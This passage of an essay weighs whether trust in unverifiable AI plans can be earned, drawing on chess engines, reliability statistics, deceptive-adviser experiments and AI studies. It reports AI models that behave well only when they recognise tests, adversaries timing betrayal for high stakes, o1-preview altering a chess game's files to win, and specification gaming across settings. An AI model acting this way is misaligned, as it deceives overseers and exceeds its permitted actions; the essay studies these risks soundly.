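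Scher and colleagues would rather limit what trained systems can do, but they explain that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their draft limits computing power instead, an imperfect substitute that inspectors can measure. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a system as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 two years earlier. This is one reason the draft also bans much of the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit partly because models of that size had so far seemed harmless, which is an appeal to a track record rather than to knowledge of what happens inside them.

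### Narrow agents and three kinds of limit

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reached a similar position with a different argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one prevents most ways of losing control.

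A chess program counts as goal-directed under this scheme because it prefers winning to losing, so its safety has to come from its narrow knowledge and few possible actions. A protein structure predictor is probably safer still. Bengio and colleagues say that an ordinary classifier, trained only to give accurate probabilities, has no goals in their sense, and the predictor seems close to that. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents groups the two programs together, but this scheme gives separate reasons for trusting each.

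For agents that do have goals, such as self-driving cars, Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting their knowledge by training them on restricted data for one task. Developers can also limit their actions, for example by letting a drug discovery program control only its laboratory robots. Bengio and colleagues say such agents "might be operated safely" if these limits make the risk of losing control small enough. They add that some risk remains, and that narrow systems could collude with one another.

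Few would dispute that an agent is safe to operate if the risk is small enough, and the difficulty is finding out whether it is. The three-part scheme helps developers with this by showing what to restrict. But Bengio and colleagues treat each part as a matter of degree, and they don't say how much knowledge or freedom would make a narrow agent unsafe.

### Between protein prediction and medical research

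The same problem appears when a laboratory asks more and more of an AI. It might start with a program that predicts a protein's shape, and then want one that designs a molecule to fit the protein. Next it might want predictions about which molecules will damage the liver, and then a system that chooses each month's experiments based on the last month's results. Eventually it might ask for the plan of a clinical trial, in which patients forget doses, drop out, and report side effects because they expected them.

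The reply works well at both ends of this series, since a structure predictor doesn't need a model of people and a good trial planner does. The cases in between are much less clear. Choosing experiments requires planning, which Yudkowsky's 2023 exception ruled out, but a chess engine also plans, in that it searches through sequences of actions. Presumably he meant planning about the wider world. A system that schedules experiments around reagent deliveries already does a little of that, and few people would call it dangerous.

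Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, proposed a threshold based on generality. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he argued that "STEM-level" AGI, general AI that can do science and engineering at a high level, will by default select outputs that competently steer the world. By this threshold, protein prediction is safe and an AI that could do a research scientist's whole job is not, but the threshold is not much help in classifying a system that does half of that job.

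It is also hard to predict how much general ability a narrow subject will require. Yudkowsky's 2012 essay uses the example of the Rubik's Cube, which is about as closed as a domain can be. It took roughly thirty years of mathematics, programming and heavy computation to show that some positions need twenty moves and to find a way of solving every position in at most twenty. A system that had to achieve this alone would need to do original research in computer science, even though its final output would be a short list of moves. On the other hand, chess and protein folding needed far less general ability than many people expected. Past experience therefore doesn't show how far a purely medical AI could get before it needed more general ability.

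Given this uncertainty, MIRI proposes that researchers guess the burden of each capability, keep the total low, and stop at the first warning sign. This is a reasonable way to work without a known threshold, but it depends on the warning signs appearing while the system is still too weak to hide them. MIRI believes that AI companies routinely try one patch after another until the visible problem goes away, which favours systems that hide problems as much as systems that don't have them. By MIRI's account, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, already showed the sort of signs that should have stopped the imagined project.

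The reply therefore only partly meets the demand for a principled difference. Whether a system models people and can choose outputs for their effect on those people is relevant to harm, and developers can influence this through the training data. The reply also gives a rough ordering of systems by danger, since an AI trained on translated medical facts should be less dangerous than an equally skilled one trained on the internet. But it doesn't identify the point on that ordering at which a laboratory should stop.

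The reply also leaves out the systems that people now use most. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude, a model that learned from text about nearly every subject on MIRI's list of dangerous ones. Mathematicians are right to accept the proof because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by computer, and that check would have come out the same whatever Claude knew about people. Narrowness is therefore not the only good reason to rely on an output that nobody can check by reading. A doctor with a treatment plan from a general-purpose model can't cite the safety of chess engines as a reason to trust it, since the model lacks the limits that made them safe. She needs another reason, such as a test or a record of earlier plans that worked.

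## The reply that these uses do rest on trust, which has been earned

The third reply to the charge of proving too much accepts that the parallel uses rest on trust too. This is easy to accept for chess engines, since most players would agree that they trust their engines. People who give this reply think the argument against unverifiable plans is sound and, in familiar cases, harmless. For them, the question is whether the producer deserves the trust.

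The argument applies to a pocket calculator as much as to a plan for the world economy, so it can't be used to decide which of the two to worry about. A critic could object that this makes it too weak to be interesting. But it still gives a hospital a reason not to rely on a senior doctor's signature when she can't foresee what an AI's treatment plans will do. The hospital would do better to have her test the plans or investigate the model.

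The reply also makes it harder to reject superhuman plans. If a chess engine can earn trust, a planner can too, in principle, and anyone who rejects such plans has to explain how far the trust extends.

### Checking the output and checking the process

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, distinguishes output-focused verification, which examines the output itself, from process-focused verification, which examines whatever produced it. By verification he means reaching justified confidence. In this sense, you have verified that no giant pot of green spaghetti is floating behind the sun, even though you haven't gone to look.

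His main example is a new solar cell. Measuring how much sunlight it turns into electricity is output-focused. Process-focused evidence includes the manufacturer's record of making other cells that work, an explanation of how it built this one and on what principles, and the expectation that it would be sued if it lied. A track record is therefore only one kind of evidence about a producer. Deep Blue's programmers had another, since they knew how it searched.

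Inspection and independent tests are both output-focused. An auditor's report on the solar cell can be too, as long as the auditor's reliability doesn't depend on the manufacturer's. An auditor that the manufacturer funds and staffs doesn't meet this condition.

Few checks rely on the output alone. If you ask for two numbers that multiply to give a third, you can do the multiplication, and even a superintelligence couldn't fool you about the result. The tests for a solar cell are less secure. Carlsmith asks whether you could rule out an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence building a cell that passed them all but didn't work. If you couldn't, your confidence in the tests depends partly on knowing that an ordinary company made the cell. He still suspects that people with help from AI could recognize a cancer cure that works and isn't catastrophically harmful.

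He also observes that much of what people know already rests on trust in experts, track records and incentives. This supports the reply, because it makes trust in a chess engine look ordinary. But he adds that when a failure would be an unrecoverable catastrophe, nobody can verify the output by waiting to see whether it fails. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the producer's earlier outputs are an obvious source.

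### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a producer fails with the same probability p each time, and one failure makes no difference to the next. The probability of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Setting that probability to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

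For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the bound is about one in 334, and after 10,000 it is about one in 3,340.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the "95 per cent" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, which you could say only if you had an opinion about the rate before looking at the record.

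Whether a given bound is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a player values a lost game at $10, a laboratory loses $20,000 when it wastes a month on a wrong prediction, and an irreversible catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Multiplying each loss by the bound gives the expected loss per use if the failure rate is as high as the bound:

| Loss from one failure | After 1,000 clean uses | After 10,000 clean uses |
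|---|---|---|
| A lost game ($10) | 3 cents | 0.3 cents |
| A wasted laboratory month ($20,000) | $60 | $6 |
| An irreversible catastrophe (8 billion deaths) | 24 million deaths | 2.4 million deaths |

At a rate of one failure in 334, the player and the laboratory should expect about three failures in the next thousand uses. They can absorb those, so they can carry on. When the possible failure is the catastrophe, 10,000 clean uses are far too few. It would take about 24 billion to bring the expected number of deaths below one.

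This treatment is harsh on the producer, because it assumes the worst rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns against using such a bound in a decision as if it were the probability of failure. It discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's rate. If you start from the view that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and then take the 167 patients into account, the probability of a serious reaction in the next patient is about 0.02 per cent.

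Background knowledge can therefore count for much more than the record, but it has to be real knowledge. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the probability that a method will work next time, after n successes in n attempts, as (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone who started with no idea how often it succeeds. After 1,000 successes, the chance of failure is one in 1,002. That is about a third of the bound, but it still means eight million expected deaths in the last row of the table. A shorter record is more realistic for very large plans. If an AI had produced ten plans for national economies and all ten had worked, the chance that the next would fail would be one in twelve.

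Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software that can kill people when it fails. One standard for airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. But if you have no prior opinion about a program and it runs for some period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will last as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that existing methods, even combined, could not demonstrate this level of reliability for complex software.

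Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are correct.

People are justified in boarding aircraft partly because engineers can change a trusted design a little at a time, so some of the confidence in one model carries over to the next. This works less well for software. An AI is most useful when its plan is unlike anything people have tried, and very little confidence carries over to such a plan.

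### Whether the next use resembles the earlier ones

The bound assumes that the next use resembles the earlier ones and that the producer does not behave differently when more is at stake.

Even ordinary software may not be as reliable in new conditions as it was in testing. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have the same difficulty, because a vision system's failure rate can change with the conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, therefore uses separate failure probabilities for different situations.

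Splitting a record up like this can greatly weaken it. Suppose a chess player has followed her engine 1,000 times without regret, but only ten of those positions were completely blocked, so that neither side could make progress. For blocked positions alone, the bound is 26 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, misjudges. White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, but Stockfish scores the position as clearly winning for White until its search nears the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without progress.

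People may also use an AI's output in ways its track record doesn't cover. In *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, a player is allowed to ask an AI for the best move once per game. She plays it, can't work out how to continue, and loses. The move was the best one available, but the AI earned its record in games where it also chose the later moves. A government that adopts the first step of an AI's plan and then improvises would face a similar problem.

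Carlsmith discusses how someone might extend trust beyond the cases they can check. For example, physics problems might come in three levels of difficulty, with people able to check answers only at the first two. They could train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good answers on the third. This is better than assuming that hard problems are like easy ones, because it tests one step from easier problems to harder ones. But he notes that the inference fails if the AI can distinguish the answers people can check from those they can't, and gives bad answers only where they can't.

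### A producer that waits for high stakes

Suppose a company uses a program to choose its contracts. The program chooses perfectly when less than $1 million is at stake, but above that it picks a contract that lets an accomplice take all the money. After 10,000 small contracts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, so the company might expect to lose at most $30,000 on a contract worth $100 million, when the true expected loss is the full $100 million. The calculation is correct for small contracts but has no bearing on the large one.

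Suppose the company starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that it has this dishonest program, and that otherwise it has an honest one that makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 uses on average. The honest program has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 contracts without a mistake, while the dishonest one is certain to do so. By Bayes' theorem, a spotless record should therefore raise the company's suspicion from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If the honest program never made mistakes either, the suspicion would stay at 1 per cent however long the record grew.

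The 1 per cent has to be based on evidence about the producer other than its record. For a chess engine the figure can be practically zero, because the engine runs the same search in a friendly game as in a world championship and has no information about which it is playing. A general-purpose model can often infer how much is at stake from the request.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, study a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before its developer uses it 10,000 times. The developer starts out thinking it equally likely that the assistant is trustworthy and that it wants to write insecure code once it is in use. The value of the clean tests depends on how an untrustworthy assistant would behave:

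- If it sabotages every task with a fixed probability of 1 per cent, passing all the tests brings the odds that the assistant is untrustworthy below one in 20,000.
- If it can recognize tests, it behaves well in all of them, and the odds stay even.
- If it can't tell tests from real use, then under simple assumptions about what it wants, its best policy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it does, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in the 10,000 uses.

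The last case is encouraging, because testing catches most such assistants and restrains the others. But this works only if the tests look exactly like real use. A developer can probably manage that for routine programming, but it is hard to see how anyone could convincingly stage the handover of a national economy. Kovařík and colleagues also show that if real use often contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, an untrustworthy AI may do best to wait for that sign before misbehaving, in which case extra tests make no difference.

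A system doesn't need strategic awareness to behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast copying, so they measured the copying rate in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and fast in the others. Nothing in them represented an experimenter, but selection favoured whatever passed the check. A narrow producer's record can therefore still be misleading if its developers kept only the versions that did well on recognizable tests.

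Economists have long known about the same problem among people. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. That person can show reliability only by behaving reliably, so they benefit from building a reputation and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. Trusting people can still be sensible. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as checking on a partner less often, which saves effort. In its evolutionary model, trusting strategies succeed even against partners who cooperate until the checks become less frequent and then cheat. But the agents in the model all have similar abilities, and those who are cheated can keep playing after losing a round. Neither condition holds for a superhuman planner with one irreversible opportunity to cheat.

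A defender of earned trust therefore needs an argument beyond the track record. Carlsmith describes the two possible arguments, that the AI isn't capable of this kind of deception or that it isn't motivated to attempt it. The first is easy to make for Deep Blue. For a capable general-purpose model, people would probably have to rely on the second, and they would need evidence of its motives beyond its good behaviour.

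### Limiting the damage instead

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and the discussion so far has covered only the probability. People can also limit the size, and unlike a track record, that limit still works against an adversarial producer. If the company never lets its program handle a contract above $50,000, the program can't take more than $50,000 at a time, however dishonest it is.

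Some software developers already think this way. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute discussion that the three led with 22 people at a conference in Irsee, Germany, in July 2026. They discussed how the participants use AI agents for software architecture, the large decisions about how to divide a system into parts and how those parts interact. One participant was willing to accept proposals without fully understanding them "if I can estimate that the blast radius", meaning the damage a mistake could do, "is more or less [bounded]". Another grew more frightened the closer the work came to a live database with ten million users.

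According to van Heesch and colleagues, the group strongly agreed that the amount of checking should depend on how critical a decision is, which they understood as a combination of uncertainty and the cost of changing it later. Some accepted proposals they found only plausible when the risk was limited, while others insisted on fully understanding every decision. Even those who accepted such proposals didn't rely on trust alone, since the group wanted AI-written code to go through the same automated tests as code written by people.

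The study shows that some experienced people reason like this and how they defend it, but it is too small to show how common the practice is. The participants all came from one conference, and of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and only 6 worked in industry. They talked in a single large group, where confident speakers can make agreement look wider than it is. Van Heesch and colleagues recorded what people said about their work but didn't observe the work or count the failures that followed, so the discussion is no evidence that accepting bounded risks turns out well.

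Van Heesch and colleagues describe one way the practice could go wrong. In "fly-by approval", an agent asks for permission so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. They worry that people who do this gradually lose their understanding of the whole system. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on a bounded blast radius, because they need to understand the system to estimate how far damage could spread.

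It is easiest to estimate how much damage a system could do when someone has built limits into it. One participant was content not to know what went on inside a component as long as it was contained and its properties could be measured from outside. The rules of chess contain a move in this way. Estimating the damage from a plan that will act on an economy requires foreseeing what the plan could cause, and the argument against unverifiable plans starts from the claim that people can't foresee this. They would have to limit what the plan can affect before anyone carries it out, and they couldn't take the planner's word for where the limits are.

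## Chess moves from engines and from advisers who may be lying

A player who follows a chess engine has two protections. The moves can't affect anything beyond the board, and they aren't chosen to make her lose. People who compare superhuman plans with chess moves rarely say which protection they have in mind. A plan for an economy would lack the first and might lack the second. Experimenters have removed each protection separately. Some replaced the engine with advisers who try to make the player lose, and others kept the goal of winning but gave an AI access to more than the board.

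### How an engine picks a move

A chess engine looks ahead assuming that both sides will play as well as they can. Suppose it is comparing moves A and B, and the opponent has two good replies to each. After A, one reply leaves the player a pawn ahead and the other leaves her three pawns behind. After B, she is either half a pawn ahead or level. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the player, so the engine scores A at minus three pawns and B at zero, and picks B.

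Programmers call this the minimax rule, and a real engine applies it many moves deep. To save time, it abandons any line that can no longer change the decision. Once it has valued B at zero and found the reply that leaves A three pawns down, it doesn't need to examine other replies to A. An engine can't search to the end of most games, so it stops partway and estimates who is winning. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, notes that Stockfish became much stronger when its developers added a neural network to make these estimates.

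Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. A person who looked at one position a second for eight hours a day would need about 47 years to look at that many. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. With a 44-point lead, it would be expected to score about 56 per cent against the older version, counting a draw as half a win.

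A player can look up the moves an engine predicts will follow and play them through on a board, which often makes a surprising move understandable. But to find out why some other move fails, she usually has to consult the engine again, so she is still relying on the source of the move she is checking. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can easily tell whether an engine wins, but not whether a particular move was right.

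### Advisers that try to make the player lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of chess oracle: a friendly one that gives advice to help the player win, and an "anti-aligned" one that gives advice to make her lose. Both play far better than she does. She knows the probability of getting each kind, but not which one she has. An anti-aligned oracle is likely enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it, so she can benefit only by choosing which advice to follow.

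At first, all the participants would be programs: the player, the two oracles, and an opponent trained without any knowledge of oracles. They would learn by playing huge numbers of games, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess. The player would choose a move before receiving advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice affected its choice. Miller and colleagues particularly wanted to know how low the chance of a friendly oracle must be before a well-trained player ignores all advice. If the player still used advice when the chance was 25 per cent, that would be better news for people dealing with a powerful AI than if it stopped at 40 per cent.

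A hostile oracle needs to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, because the player would notice terrible moves and stop listening. If the opponent fails to punish one of these moves, the player may see what was wrong with it and learn that the oracle is hostile. If the oracle gives too much good advice to gain her confidence, she may get so far ahead that she can win without the oracle's help.

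To make a bad move look good, a hostile adviser needs a model of how its user sees the board, which an ordinary chess engine doesn't have. An adviser can therefore be restricted to chess and still choose moves to get past the person checking them. The restriction limits the user's loss to one game, but it doesn't make the advice worth taking.

Even a friendly oracle can't prove its good intentions by declaring them, because a hostile one can say the same thing. The best moves sometimes look bizarre to people, so the friendly oracle may have to find moves that both are strong and look strong.

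Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when an oracle's actions can reveal whether it is friendly, even though its words can't. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle, which may be friendly or hostile, recommends one each time. If friendly oracles are common enough, a friendly one should recommend the door with the great prize first. The player can then trust its second recommendation, because a hostile oracle would never help her win the great prize just to mislead her about the small one.

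Now suppose the great prize is worth $1,000, and one of the empty doors hides a trap that costs her $1 million but goes off only if she opens that door second. A hostile oracle will give her the $1,000 to gain her trust, so finding the great prize no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. Good advice is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile adviser would lose more by giving it than it could gain later. In a single game of chess, a hostile adviser can lose a lot by giving good advice, because the player may win. A hostile AI that gave a government ten good economic plans before a ruinous one would lose very little by comparison.

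Miller and colleagues did not think chess could prepare anyone for an AI that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. They also worried that developers who had outwitted a chess oracle might wrongly conclude they could handle a much more powerful system.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, volunteers tried something similar with human advisers. A weak player faced a computer while three stronger players advised him over a chat server. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make him lose. The organiser ruled out anything like a track record, such as letting the player watch the advisers play one another beforehand, because people who ask a powerful AI for a plan may not get a trial run.

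*Deception Chess* describes the first game. Alex, the player, was rated roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers about 1500 to 1600. The organiser was the honest adviser. Alex played against Komodo 12, which Chess.com rated at 1600, though the organiser thought 1200 to 1300 was more realistic. By the organiser's estimate, Alex would expect to score only about 5 to 15 per cent without help.

The liars, Adam and Aphyer, began by recommending good moves. On move 17 Adam suggested pushing a pawn, and hardly anyone objected. The honest adviser had considered two replies but missed the one the computer played, and the push was Alex's first big mistake.

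On move 21 the honest adviser supported an aggressive queen move. Aphyer privately thought it was clearly the best move, and so argued against it, inventing a danger that the queen would get trapped and hinting that the suggestion was a plot. Alex played a quieter move. The participants later checked the game with an engine and found that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

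The computer then made several mistakes. On move 30 the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone was suspicious of it and Alex chose another move. Miller and colleagues had expected friendly oracles to face this difficulty. Alex won anyway, after about two and a half hours. He then gave a 70 per cent probability that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He asked whether each suggestion left him better off than the alternatives, took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided positions that looked risky. He said he was playing better than he would have alone, and that judging a move was much easier than finding one. This fits Christiano's view that verifying a solution is easier than producing it, at least when the advisers are only moderately better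 than the person they advise.

Alex doubted that his method would work against much stronger advisers. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed too soon. Aphyer thought sabotage would have been quite likely with another 15 moves, but also admitted playing the part too badly for the game to reveal much about a superhuman AI. The organiser found the result mildly encouraging, but had wanted a wider gap in skill and more time. A hostile AI would presumably not accidentally rescue people from their mistakes, and it might have many more chances to deceive them.

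The gap was wider in the second game. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Their opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was probably too high. Max sometimes misread the notation, and at least once played a different pawn move from the one his advisers suggested.

On move 22, with Max's queen under attack, a liar named Blake suggested capturing a rook with a knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted this was a terrible blunder. Time was running short, and Max took the rook immediately. The computer captured his queen and checkmated him 12 moves later.

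Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing his queen. He hadn't realized that there were two liars, but once the organiser told him, he correctly identified the other one with 90 per cent confidence. Max still lost, while Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. Knowing who is lying doesn't help much if you can't tell what to do instead or don't have time to work it out.

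The organiser mainly blamed the lack of time, but the difference in skill also seemed to help the liars. Max couldn't follow a discussion of more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which Conor found made his suggestions harder to justify.

One commenter argued that Max's confusion and hurry were part of what the experiment should measure, since people who take advice from an AI will also be confused and short of time. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the moves would lose even with three honest advisers. Both could be right, in which case the result doesn't show how much harm the lying did.

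The organiser later regretted arranging only two games. Because the players, advisers and opponents were different in each, the games can't establish how the danger grows with the gap in skill. They do show two ways in which a person's judgement of advice can fail to match the outcome.

### How much one adviser can change

Keren's experiments suggest that an adviser could be honest for nearly a whole chess game and still decide the result by lying. He had two copies of Stockfish play each other at the strength of an ordinary club player, and gave White a few moves from a much stronger version. White's average score without help was about 0.51, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed move raised it to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Five moves at random moments raised it only to 0.59. Keren measured help rather than sabotage, but a single bad move can lose a winning position,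 so sabotage probably needs no more moves than help does.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, tested lying with AI advisers. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each position and voted on a move, sometimes with one of them arguing dishonestly for a weak choice. The researchers developed the liar's tactics over many rounds, keeping those that did more damage and were harder to detect. With 20 games in each condition, the typical results were:

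| Group | Final position with no liar | Final position with the strongest liar |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2 pawns ahead | Almost 3 pawns behind |
| Warned that one member might be lying | Half a pawn ahead | 1.5 pawns ahead |

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that a group shouldn't try to find its own liars, because members warned about possible liars accused honest colleagues and played worse when nobody was lying. But the warning helped a great deal when there was a liar, so whether it is worth giving depends on how common liars are. The sample was also small, at 20 games per condition.

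A separate program worked better. It read the discussions and silently removed any member it classified as likely to be lying, and groups protected this way finished about 2.6 pawns ahead against the strongest liar. However, the program was trained on labelled examples of dishonest advice. Researchers can produce many such examples in chess because an engine can measure how bad each recommended move is, but nobody has a comparable engine for economic plans.

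### Playing the computer instead of the board

The advisers in these experiments could only recommend moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told several language models to beat Stockfish, which was much stronger than any of them. It also let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game.

Some of the models tampered with the game. Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. No other model tried unless the researchers gave hints. The methods included changing the computer's record of where the pieces stood and getting moves from Stockfish itself. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task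 was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the position so heavily in its favour that its opponent resigned.

Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* adds that a later repeat of the study with OpenAI's o3 found a larger effect. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, quotes the original study's conclusions that AI is not close to taking over civilian and military infrastructure, but that companies may be deploying it faster than anyone can make it safe.

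Critics objected to the word "cheating" because the instructions told the models to win and didn't forbid changing files. A programmer who edits a chess position to test software, after all, has done nothing wrong. A Palisade researcher answered that the rules of chess are well known and that most of the models left the files alone under the same instructions. The critics have a point about the models' motives, because an ambiguous request can produce strange behaviour without any bad intent.

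The comparison with plans doesn't depend on who is right about that. Whether a domain is closed depends on what a particular system can do. Stockfish and the language models were playing the same game on the same computer, but only the models could output anything other than moves. Arbital's examples of cheating in a real room were hypothetical, but these cases happened, although the models rarely succeeded.

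*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess study as a single toy setting and tests models in eight others. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording a sale that shouldn't count. Every model exploited flawed instructions at least sometimes in most settings. The rates were highest for Grok 4 and lowest for two Claude models. In four pairs of models, training by reinforcement learning to reason through problems raised the rate by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

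These results make it unlikely that the chess study's findings are peculiar to chess. In most of the settings, the models were pursuing a high score by means nobody had intended, and the results don't show that they were working against their users. An AI can go beyond the domain its users had in mind without being hostile.

Removing obvious exits may not be enough to confine a general-purpose model. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of behaviour, includes chess and Go games in which the model can't run system commands, browse the web or delegate work to other models. It can still reach a service that evaluates positions and ranks moves for the model's opponent, and the test counts how often the model queries that service for help. The instructions don't explicitly prohibit this, so a model that does so may again have misunderstood what its users wanted.

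### Mistakes by programs that nobody can beat

An ordinary engine's advice can be wrong even though the engine can't tamper with its computer and isn't trying to mislead anyone. Fluri and colleagues found a way to catch some of these errors without knowing the right answers. If the engine values two equivalent positions very differently, at least one of the values must be wrong. For example, swapping White's and Black's positions shouldn't change the prospects of whoever is to move. And if the engine recommends a move, its estimate should stay about the same after someone plays that move.

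Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that estimates results on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They tested its recommended moves in 400,000 positions. Playing the move changed the estimate by more than 0.25 in about 800 positions and by more than 0.5 in about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. That move let White force checkmate, and after it was played, Leela's estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

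Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of three to about seven. Stockfish also failed some of the checks, though rarely by much. An engine could pass them and still be wrong, by giving two equivalent positions the same incorrect value.

Go programs have a more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program, and beat it in more than 97 per cent of games when it ran at superhuman settings. The attackers won by steering KataGo into terrible mistakes, even though they didn't play Go well themselves. Typically, KataGo misjudged the safety of a group of stones that formed a ring. Human experts learned to beat it the same way without a computer's help.

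Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was one KataGo's developers had already adopted, adding examples of the ring attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one beat the version from the end of 2023 in 65 per cent of games. After the developers added examples of that attack too, another attacker beat the version from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the resulting network at a moderate search depth, and training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. The third defence, using a different type of neural network, didn't remove the weakness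 either.

KataGo had an excellent record against ordinary opponents, but that record was weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who were searching for its mistakes. This matters less to a chess player at her club, whose opponent probably hasn't studied her engine's weaknesses. But a company that followed an AI's business plans might have competitors with a strong reason to look for the AI's weaknesses.

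Researchers can also search for positions that are hard for chess engines. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes positions generated by reinforcement learning that Stockfish often takes a long time to solve. Other positions are hard for engines but easy for people. For example, Stockfish wrongly evaluates some blocked positions as wins when even a beginner can see that they are draws.

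Stockfish's developers could probably fix this. According to a commenter under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, they keep a change only if it does well in a long series of games between versions of Stockfish, and recognizing blocked positions hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Because the developers select for wins across many games, a rare mistake can survive for years. A player who trusts the engine in one of these positions will keep trying to win, and the game will end in a draw.

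## Protein structure predictions and the laboratory tests behind them

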